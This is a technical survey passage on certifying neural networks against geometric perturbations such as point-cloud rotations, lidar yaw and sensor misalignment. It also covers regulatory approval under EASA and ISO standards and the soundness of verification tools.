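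Some of the loss with larger clouds is avoidable. Lorenz and colleagues trained a PointNet for 2,048 points with interval bounds in the training objective. They certified 94.9% against independent shifts of up to 0.01 in every coordinate of every point, although the network's accuracy was only 77.4%. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) reports tighter bounds for the maximum, which improved certification on seven PointNets.

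### Voting over exact rotations

Randomised smoothing also benefits from the lack of interpolation. Rotating a point set by 20° and then by 10° about the same axis is the same as rotating it by 30°, apart from rounding. This condition fails for pictures but holds for point sets, so a vote over randomly rotated copies gives a certified range of angles without any allowance for interpolation error. The distinction between individual and distributional guarantees also disappears, because software can exactly undo the rotation of a received point set.

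*TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) uses this vote for rotations about a fixed axis. Rotations about different axes need another method, because turning 10° about one axis and then 10° about another is not a 20° turn about an axis between them. For these, TPC samples many rotations and adds noise to the coordinates, much as TSS covers the rotations of a picture with small balls. The distances between rotated clouds are easy to bound, because a rotation by θ radians moves a cloud by at most θ times the Euclidean norm of its coordinates.

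The table gives results for PointNet with 64 points. TPC's guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence, while those of 3DCertify are deterministic.

| Rotation | Range | 3DCertify, share of correctly classified objects (%) | 3DCertify, share of all objects, as Chu and colleagues convert it (%) | TPC, share of all objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical axis | ±20° | 96.7 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Vertical axis | ±60° | 95.7 | 81.0 | 83.8 |
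| Vertical axis | ±180° | – | – | 81.3 |
| Three axes in turn | ±2° each | 72.8 | 61.6 | 81.4 |
| Three axes in turn | ±5° each | 58.7 | 49.6 | 69.2 |
| Any axis | Up to 10° | – | – | 69.2 |

The conversion probably understates 3DCertify's results. Chu and colleagues appear to have multiplied them by an accuracy of about 85%, but if PointNet classified 92 of the 100 test objects correctly, the certified share at ±60° was 88%. That would eliminate TPC's lead for the vertical axis, but not its lead for three axes.

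If the random angles were spread evenly over the full circle, the vote would have the same expected result whichever way the object faced. Certifying ±180° would then mainly require a network that classifies most rotated copies correctly. TPC works better on clouds with more points. With 1,024 points, its certified accuracy was 90.5% within 3° and 83.8% for the full circle.

*3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) adapted DeformRS to point sets and also tested it on real scans, in which parts of an object can hide other parts. For PointNet, the average certified rotation about the vertical axis was 2.64 radians (151°) on ModelNet40 but only 0.30 radians (17°) on the real scans. Training may explain much of the difference, because only the ModelNet40 network was trained on randomly rotated objects.

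### Building the symmetry into the certificate

On a pixel grid, a network can be exactly symmetric only under quarter turns. Point sets have no grid, so a network that reads them can be invariant to every rotation. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, show how to use this. They start with ordinary smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the coordinates of a cloud X and certifies every cloud within some distance r of it. If the base network is rotation-invariant, the vote is too, because the noise is equally strong in every direction. So a changed cloud X′ is safe if some rotation R brings it within that distance:

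$$\min_R \|R X' - X\| < r .$$

Here RX′ is X′ with every point rotated by R. A pure rotation of any size is safe and leaves the whole radius r for other changes.

Under ordinary smoothing, even a small rotation would exceed the certified radius. The ModelNet40 clouds had an average length of 19.17, so a 2° rotation can move a cloud by up to 0.67. With noise of 0.1 and 10,000 copies, the certified radius can't exceed about 0.32. In Schuchardt and Günnemann's test, which combined a rotation with a random change of length 0.1, the share of clouds certified by ordinary smoothing fell almost to zero at 2°. When the certificate took the invariance into account, the share stayed nearly constant up to 10°, the largest angle tested.

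They also derived the strongest certificate possible from the vote share and the invariance alone. In theory it is strictly better than the simpler rule for changes that are not pure rotations, but in this test it certified no additional samples.

The networks were versions of PointNet and DGCNN. DGCNN combines each point's features with those of its nearest neighbours, a kind of convolution on a graph instead of a grid. Schuchardt and Günnemann made both networks invariant by centring each object, aligning it with the directions in which its points spread most, and averaging the network's output over the possible alignments.

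Such symmetry can make a network more sensitive to noise. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2026) compared ten networks on five collections of objects. Three rotation-invariant designs resisted rotation best but were among the most sensitive to noise on four of the five collections. Aligning objects by the spread of their points had the same drawback. After all the networks were retrained to give similar features for clean, rotated, noisy and partly hidden objects, the best ordinary design and the best invariant design came within 2.5 percentage points of each other on new kinds of corruption. The drawback seems to depend largely on training, but only the design provides exact pose invariance.

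### Range images and the turning sensor

Range images allow ordinary convolution. *CCTNet* (2024) gives the usual projection, in which a point at horizontal angle λ lands in column

$$u = \frac{W}{2}\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\pi}\Big)$$

of an image W columns wide, and the row depends on the point's elevation. If the sensor turns about its vertical axis (yaw), every λ changes by the same amount, so all the columns shift together and wrap around at the border, as in a 360-degree picture. With columns 0.2° apart, the image has 1,800 columns and a 5° yaw shifts it by exactly 25.

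An ordinary convolution doesn't treat the left and right borders of its input as neighbours. *DeepRING* (2022) uses circular convolution, whose filters wrap around, so the features shift by exactly as many columns as the input. Keeping only every second column between layers would break this match, just as skipping rows and columns can break it for quarter turns of a picture, so *OverlapTransformer* (2022) compresses only the height. These networks recognise places from lidar scans. The last step of *MPTF-Net* (2026) adds up local features over all positions, so the final description of the place stays the same after any whole-column shift.

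In exact arithmetic, one evaluation of such a network covers all 1,800 whole-column turns. For a level sensor in a static scene, these shifts match real rotations of the sensor, because after a turn of exactly 25 columns (5°), for example, the lasers point in the same directions as before. But a turn of 0.1° falls halfway between columns, and the proof doesn't cover it. With 1,096 columns, a 5° turn is a shift of 15.2 columns, so the proof doesn't cover that turn either.

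The argument also depends on what each pixel stores. According to *Point Cloud Based Scene Segmentation* (2025), range images for segmentation typically contain x, y and z as well as distance and intensity. A yaw rotation shifts the columns but also changes the x and y values, so circular convolution alone doesn't make networks that use these images equivariant to yaw.

Pitch and roll are harder because they warp the range image nonlinearly. If the rows are 1.25° apart and the sensor pitches by 2.5°, objects straight ahead move two rows in one direction, objects behind move two rows in the other, and objects to the side tilt but stay in almost the same place.

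Interpolation can also do more damage to lidar data than to a photograph. Linear interpolation halfway between a post at 10 m and a wall at 50 m gives 30 m, where there is nothing. If the software instead projects the tilted points onto a new grid, several may land on one pixel. The distance stored there can then jump as the angle changes, so the smooth formulas for point coordinates no longer apply.

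### What a rotated point set leaves out

The certificates for point sets treat the points as fixed to the object, but when a lidar moves even slightly, its beams hit different places on the same surface. No rotation of the old points therefore gives exactly the new ones.

The number of points also falls with distance. With columns 0.2° apart and rows 1.25° apart, a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high returns about 350 points at 10 m but only about 14 at 50 m. Scaling a dense cloud doesn't reproduce this loss.

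Rotating the points also does not account for hidden surfaces. A lidar behind a car records only the car's rear. Rotating those points by 90° gives a rear that faces sideways with no side panel, which a real sensor would not record. When the car itself turns, its side comes into view and its rear may become hidden.

Finally, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 2 m during a scan of 0.1 seconds, so points from the beginning and end of the scan can be misaligned by 2 m. This full error appears where the end of the scan meets its beginning. The distortion within a single object is usually much smaller, because the lasers sweep across an object 10° wide in less than 3 milliseconds, during which the car moves about 6 cm. Software can correct for the vehicle's own motion if the speed is known, but other moving objects remain distorted.

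A verifier could enclose this distortion exactly, although none of the certificates above include it. If the scanner recorded a point at position p, s seconds before the end of the scan, and the velocity correction is v, the corrected position is p + sv. This is linear in v, so the Taylor error is zero. Unlike rotation, this distortion would need no approximation before the network.

### Certificates for whole detectors

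*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies detectors that locate a car from a camera image and a lidar scan. The guarantees cover turns of the car in front by up to 30° either way, or changes in its distance between 10 and 15 m. The scenes come from CARLA, a driving simulator that produces new sensor data for each position of the car. The data therefore include newly visible surfaces and changes in point density, which rotating an existing point set would not produce.

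The method checks closely spaced positions across the range of movement, 0.1° apart for rotation. At each position, it makes 1,000 copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise to their pixels and lidar points, and runs the detector on every copy. A detector outputs numbers, so the smoothed system takes the median of the confidence score and of each box coordinate instead of a majority vote.

The guarantee between positions works through percentiles. Suppose that every intermediate scene is within $M_x$ of a sampled one in the image and within $M_p$ in the point cloud, and that the noise levels are $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_p$. The median confidence in an intermediate scene is then at least the lowest value, over the sampled positions, of the percentile

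$$q = \Phi\Big(-\sqrt{M_x^2/\sigma_x^2 + M_p^2/\sigma_p^2}\Big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both distances are half the noise level, q is 24%. A low percentile above 0.8 at every sampled position thus certifies a median confidence above 0.8 throughout the movement.

The same argument gives a range for each coordinate of the box. Huang and colleagues combine these ranges into a lower limit on the overlap with the true box, measured as intersection over union by volume, and require an overlap of at least 0.5. A box of the right size can meet this even if it is a third of its length out of place, which is 1.5 m for a car 4.5 m long.

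The table gives the share of 62 scenarios certified for each movement, at 95% confidence. In every row, "detected" means that the detector's confidence is at least 0.8. All four detectors use convolution. MonoCon applies it to the image grid, SECOND to a grid of small volumes in space, and the two fusion systems to both.

| Detector | Sensors | Turn within 10°: detected (%) | Turn within 10°: overlap (%) | Turn within 30°: detected (%) | Turn within 30°: overlap (%) | Distance 10–15 m: detected (%) | Distance 10–15 m: overlap (%) |
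|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8 | 0 | 75.8 | 0 | 27.4 | 0 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 88.7 | 100 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In their introduction, Huang and colleagues report 100% certified detection and 53.23% certified overlap under rotation, but the first result is for the detector FocalsConv and the second is for another detector, CLOCs. Even for CLOCs, the table lists the two guarantees separately, so at 30° they could hold together in anywhere from 3% to 50% of scenarios.

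Some of the zeros in the table reflect real failures. For turns within 15°, an attack in steps of 0.01° reduced the overlap of smoothed FocalsConv below 0.5 in every scenario. Within 10°, the attack found no failures, so that zero may come from a loose bound. SECOND usually placed its boxes well under small turns, but under attack its confidence fell below 0.8 in every scenario.

The guarantee also depends on the assumption that, within each tiny interval, no intermediate scene differs from the sampled ones by more than the scenes at the two ends differ from each other. Huang and colleagues checked this empirically but did not prove it. An object that appears only briefly between two nearby positions could violate it. In the theorem, every cloud also has the same number of points, although a real scan returns more or fewer as surfaces come into view or disappear.

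### Newer work on lidar scenes

Existing methods can certify the segmentation of objects into parts. 3DCertify certified 95.6% of correctly labelled points for rotations within 10°, and TPC certified 70.8% of all points for a full turn about the vertical axis. These tests used single objects with 64 points, not street scenes.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a geometric certificate for segmenting full lidar scans, or a deterministic one for lidar detection. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) states that deterministic verifiers do not scale to segmentation networks. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) certifies robustness by splitting a point cloud into parts and taking a vote, but it covers only the classification of single objects under small changes to their points.

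Attack tests cover much larger systems. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) attacks both segmentation and detection networks. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares data from lidars with 32 and 64 lasers and finds that denser scans improve accuracy on clean data but do not make detectors more robust. Such evidence is limited because, as *Hi-ALPS* (2025) explains, a successful attack may reflect a weak detector or an unusually strong attack.

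### Misaligned cameras and lidars

A fusion system also needs the relative position and orientation of its sensors. A rotation error of 0.5° displaces a point 50 m away by 44 cm. The evidence on how detectors handle such errors is empirical. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that its detector kept 98.1% of its clean score under a 0.5° camera error with a module that aligns the two sensors' features, and 96.7% without it. At 2°, the module improved the score by 6.5 points.

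Which sensor has moved also matters. In *FlowCalib* (2026), a 3° yaw error of the lidar and an opposite error of the camera gave the same misalignment between the two, but the lidar error caused most of the loss in detection performance. A certificate that covers only the angle between the sensors would not capture this difference. Sensor movement also affects detectors that use only cameras. In *NCGR*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated changing errors in the positions and angles of five cameras, and their correction raised the detection score from 28.0% to 39.7%.

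Smoothing could in principle certify a detector against an alignment error about one fixed axis in the same way as against an uncertain lens constant. It would use the median of the detector's outputs instead of a majority vote. Unlike COMMIT, smoothing would not need a simulator or an assumption about intermediate scenes, but it would require running the detector many times on every scan.

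## Can these guarantees support the approval of a safety-critical system?

So far, "certificate" has meant a proof about one network and one input. To an aviation authority, certification is a legal decision that a whole product may enter service. The authority bases that decision on evidence about design, data, software, hardware and operation, which could include a mathematical certificate. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, verified steering networks in a simulator. They warn that their word "certified" has no regulatory meaning, and that such proofs can be part of a safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough) but can't replace one.

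### What the authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its expectations in a concept paper on machine learning. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. Binding rules are not yet in force. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and had not yet responded to comments on them in September 2026. For now, EASA applies its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions.

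Issue 02 consists of numbered objectives, each with "anticipated means of compliance", the kinds of evidence that EASA expects to accept. Four of the objectives are directly relevant to geometric certificates. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work.

| Objective | What the applicant should show | Role of formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | A numerical limit on how far performance in service can differ from performance in development | None named |
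| LM-12 | Stability under expected input changes, such as sensor noise, over the whole operational design domain | None named |
| LM-13 | Robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog, and against adversarial inputs | "Promising", but so far limited to local evaluations |
| IMP-06 | That converting the trained model for its target computer has not harmed its defined properties | Expected to be necessary |

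None of the four mentions rotation or lens distortion, but a rotation certificate fits LM-12 best because an aircraft's 2° bank on approach is an expected disturbance. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour under Issue 02, but it recommended no specific method.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates models whose weights are fixed before approval from models that keep learning in service, and it favours starting with lower-risk uses. A certificate holds for one set of weights, so it suits only fixed models. EASA does not currently accept applications that learn in service. More detailed guidance for both the US and Europe should come from a joint industry guideline, which SAE International and EUROCAE presented at an FAA meeting (*ARP6983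 / ED-324*, 2025).

Road vehicles have their own standards. As Ghalan and colleagues describe them, ISO 26262 assigns safety requirements to components whose failure modes engineers can list, ISO 21448 covers hazards that exist without any malfunction, and ISO/PAS 8800 extends the safety argument to AI components. A network that misreads a sign because the road tilts the car by 2° is an ISO 21448 hazard, since every part works as designed.

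ISO/IEC (2025) lists ISO 26262 among the standards that recommend formal verification for safety-critical software. For ordinary software, that means proving that code meets a written specification, but nobody can specify in pixel values what a runway looks like. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A draft of its next part defines stability as "invariant output under specified perturbations on input", which a geometric certificate proves for a single image.

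### From recorded images to images in service

LM-12 covers the whole operational design domain, but an aircraft in service will never receive exactly the image that the certificate covers. One response is to estimate the share of new images that would be certified from the share of test images that were, which works if the test images are independent samples of the conditions in service. Super-DeepG certified 98 of 100 digits for rotations within 30°, so with 95% confidence, at least 93% of new digits from the same source would also be certified.

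Aviation needs much smaller failure rates. If all n test images are certified, the share of new images that can't be certified is below about 3/n at the same confidence. To show that this share is below one in a million, an applicant would need three million independent images, all certified. At Super-DeepG's 0.40 seconds per digit, the proofs would take about two weeks. Collecting the images would be harder. A minute of video at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 images, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical and therefore not independent.

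EASA takes a similar view under LM-04, noting that limits derived from the complexity of a large network are often too loose unless there is an unreasonable amount of training data. Limits derived from testing avoid this problem but also need a large test set. Either way, the inference fails if conditions in service differ from those in the test set.

An operator could instead compute a certificate for each frame as it arrives. But nobody has labelled that frame, so the proof would show only that the network gives the same answer throughout the range, and that answer could be wrong.

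### Verifying every position in a modelled world

*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) starts from states of the world instead of recorded images. Its program, Tiler, needs a list of all relevant states and an exact rule for the image that each state produces. The state also determines the correct answer, so Tiler can prove that the network's output is close to that answer.

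In the case study, a camera looks along a straight road with painted lines. Its sideways offset varies by up to 40 units (about 2 m) either way, and its viewing angle by up to 60°. A small convolutional network estimates the offset and angle from a 32×32-pixel image.

Tiler divides the possible offsets and angles into 960,000 cells, each 0.1 unit by 0.1°. As the camera moves within a cell, the ray through each pixel sweeps over a small patch of road, and the lightest and darkest points of that patch give the pixel's range. A solver then finds the lowest and highest outputs, l′ and u′, that the network can produce from pixels in those ranges. If the true value in the cell lies between l and u, the error is at most

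$$e = \max(u'-l,\; u-l').$$

For example, if the true offset lies between 10.0 and 10.1 and the output between 9.8 and 10.4, the error is at most 0.4.

Yang and Rinard proved, in 15 hours on 40 processors, that the offset error never exceeds 12.66 units (about 63 cm) and the angle error never exceeds 7.13°. In 99% of the state space, the offset error is at most 2.65 units (13 cm). The largest errors found by sampling were 9.12 units and 4.08°, so the proven limits are fairly tight. Using a separate range for each pixel loses only a little precision here because the cells are so small.

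This is much closer to what LM-12 requires, but only for the modelled road. The model has no shadows, worn paint, traffic or lens blur. Each new state variable also multiplies the computation. Letting the camera pitch by up to 2° either way, in steps of 0.1°, would create 40 times as many cells and take 25 days if each cell took as long as before. Adding roll in the same way would take almost three years.

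Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to tell whether a given image could come from their modelled world, but it is easy to check whether the image lies within the pixel ranges of some cell. If it does, the proven output range applies to it. A deployed system could run this check and treat the network's output as unreliable whenever no cell matches, though images from a real road might almost never match one.

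### Rotation combined with rain or glare

EASA also expects performance evaluations to cover all pairs of parameters in the operational design domain. Separate certificates for rotation and fog do not cover an image that is both rotated and foggy. Suppose the margin is 2, rotation alone can reduce it by 1.5, and fog alone can reduce it by 1.2. Each certificate is valid, but if the reductions add up, they total 2.7 and the label changes.

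Some combinations are within reach of the pixel-curve method. Ghalan and colleagues model fog by blending a clear picture with a foggy one taken from the same position. Interpolation is linear in the pixel values, so if $p_0(\theta)$ and $p_1(\theta)$ are a pixel's curves in the rotated clear and foggy pictures, the same pixel in a rotated blend of strength s is

$$(1-s)\,p_0(\theta) + s\,p_1(\theta).$$

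A verifier could enclose this function over small boxes of s and θ. Dividing the angle range into four intervals and the fog strength range into 16 would require 64 proofs per image.

Rain and glare are harder to certify against. Drops on a lens stay in place when the scene rotates, so one formula can't move the drops and the scene together. Ghalan and colleagues left rain out because their simulator draws it with a random element, which a blend of two fixed images can't represent.

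### When the correct answer moves with the picture

Most of the methods in this field certify a class label, but a landing system has to locate the runway. If the picture rotates by 2°, the label "runway" should stay the same, but a runway corner 300 pixels from the centre should move by about 10 pixels. A proof that the output hardly changes would therefore be a proof of failure. If q is the corner's position in the original picture and $R_\theta q$ its position after the rotation, the right property is

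$$\|f(g_x(\theta)) - R_\theta q\| \le \text{tolerance} \quad\text{for every } \theta \text{ in the range}.$$

This adds little difficulty in principle, because a verifier can also enclose the moving target between two lines.

Few methods go this far. The keypoint certificates of Luo and colleagues suit changes in brightness but not camera motion. COMMIT certifies the overlap of detected boxes, but in a simulator and with a stated probability of error. Votes at VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, are another measure of interest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists a benchmark based on the object detector YOLO, but only in the extended track, which is for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted to include in the regular track.

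### Can an authority trust the verifier?

A certificate depends on both a theorem and the program that applies it, and the program may be wrong even when the theorem is correct. Durand and colleagues had to correct earlier pixel-curve code, and Fischer and colleagues had to correct their own published results.

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and gives zero for an undecided case, so a tool with 14 correct answers and one error scores below a tool that answers nothing. The verifier α,β-CROWN won in 2025, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. It won again in 2026, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT, when the organisers ranked 13 tools.

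A high rank does not prove that a verifier is sound. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance, so a verifier usually loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some benchmarks make this unlikely. For the vision transformer benchmark, the team that proposed it removed most images on which an attack succeeded, and acknowledges that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, exists specifically to test whether verifiers are sound.

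The ranked tools also differ in what they guarantee. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT's developers say it accounts for floating-point rounding. NNV can fall back on a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and SobolBox's developer describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

Rounding is a problem even for correct code. In 32-bit arithmetic, starting with 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting before adding gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore produce different scores from the same network. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that fell slightly outside the stated limits. As *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* explains, this meant that one tool could prove a property, another could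 refute it, and both could count as correct.

The 2026 rules require every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted inputs. If its output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but the organisers don't treat a conflicting proof from another tool as wrong. They acknowledge that results in borderline cases can depend on how the software runs the network.

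An aircraft may also run the network on different hardware, or use a compressed version with less precise weights, either of which can change its scores. If no score in the certified range changes by more than η, the gap between two scores shrinks by at most 2η, so a proven margin above 2η still guarantees the label. Under IMP-06, EASA expects formal methods to be necessary for tasks like proving such an η. This proof may be easier to introduce into an approval process than a claim about every image in service.

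### The case for proof between test conditions

Supporters of formal verification point to the limits of testing. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that showing an improvement on a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km would take about 6.6 billion km of test driving. They object that test cases are finite, whereas a disturbance such as fog can occur at any strength.

Ghalan and colleagues trained two small convolutional steering networks for each of two simulated roads, a highway and an urban arterial road. One network in each pair was trained only on clear weather, and the other also on fog, night and low sun. At points along each route, the researchers captured a clear picture and a disturbed one from the same position. The verifier then bounded how far the steering could change at every blend of the two pictures, from 0% to 100%.

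The safety limit is a steering error of 0.84°, derived from the car's geometry. At 20 mph, an error of that size held for 1.85 seconds moves the car 0.67 m sideways, to the edge of its lane. Ghalan and colleagues call a network certified if its average steering change along the route can't exceed this limit, even if the strength of the disturbance varies from point to point.

On the highway, the proofs matched the driving tests in all six cases with a disturbance. For example, the network trained only in clear weather received a certificate for fog and then drove through it safely. On the arterial road, the same kind of network left its lane in fog and in low sun. Its average steering change at full strength was only 69% of the limit in fog and 37% in low sun, so the network would have passed a check that used only the full-strength pictures. The verifier found higher values at intermediate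 strengths, with 101% of the limit at 41% fog and 187% at 60% low sun. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure occurred between the test cases.

That conclusion goes too far. The car left its lane with the fog at full strength, so an ordinary driving test had already found the failure, and a larger steering change in thinner fog can't explain a crash in thick fog. A more likely explanation is that the average hides short errors. The arterial route has 133 measured points, about 1.6 seconds apart. An error of five times the limit at a single point raises the average by less than 4% of the limit, but if it lasted 1.85 seconds, it would carry the car more than 3 m sideways. The proof about the average is sound, but the link between that average and staying in the lane is based on experiments.

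The approach covered more conditions than anyone could test. Ten strengths at each of 133 points give 10¹³³ combinations, and the verifier bounded them all in minutes. For the network trained in all conditions, the verifier found patterns of varying fog and darkness that exceeded the limit, although the network had driven safely in constant fog and at night. Real fog varies along a road, so these patterns are worth testing.

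Failed proofs can also guide redesign. Ghalan and colleagues found that adding layers made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider than adding the same number of neurons within layers, so they built wide, shallow networks. Yang and Rinard's map of error bounds shows where the network needs work, because the network does make large errors in most of the regions with large bounds. EASA suggests adding failures found by formal methods to the training data. On this view, even the runway classifier's 1% certified rate is useful, because it shows engineers which property to train for.

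### The sceptical case

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) describe their attempt to use these tools. They used a small robot car to collect 385 pictures of a Lego road, then trained a convolutional network with 234,136 parameters to find the centre of the track. They wanted to prove that small, independent changes to the pixels would not move the network's estimate far.

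The first tool, α,β-CROWN, would have needed modification because the network outputs coordinates instead of a class. Four other verifiers could be installed through DNNV, a common interface. Two did not support the network's operations, one stopped with an error, and one gave an inconclusive answer.

NNV did produce bounds. On a picture 112 pixels wide and high, with a change of 0.001 in the normalised pixel values, the bounds allowed the track's centre to be anywhere from 9 to 107 horizontally and 19 to 97 vertically. At 0.01, they covered the whole picture. Bukhari and colleagues also trained a second network with an objective that included the desired property. This network satisfied the property far more often in tests, but its proven bounds were no tighter.

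They interpret the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive. The bounds alone can't show this, because an incomplete verifier can also give wide bounds for a stable network. Their network contains max-pooling layers and a tanh function, which they say many verifiers handle badly or not at all. Ghalan and colleagues avoided both and had only one unknown number per picture instead of 12,544 independent pixels. The two results are therefore compatible, since proofs are feasible for small networks designed for verification but may be useless for a network that wasn't.

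Some of the practical complaints are less serious now. The 2026 competition introduced a stricter common language for stating properties, with ready-made software to read it, and α,β-CROWN supports both max pooling and tanh. Better tools do not resolve Bukhari and colleagues' more basic objection that engineers can rarely describe the full set of realistic images, so they verify small regions around the pictures they already have. Bukhari and colleagues write that this leaves no real guarantees for unseen data.
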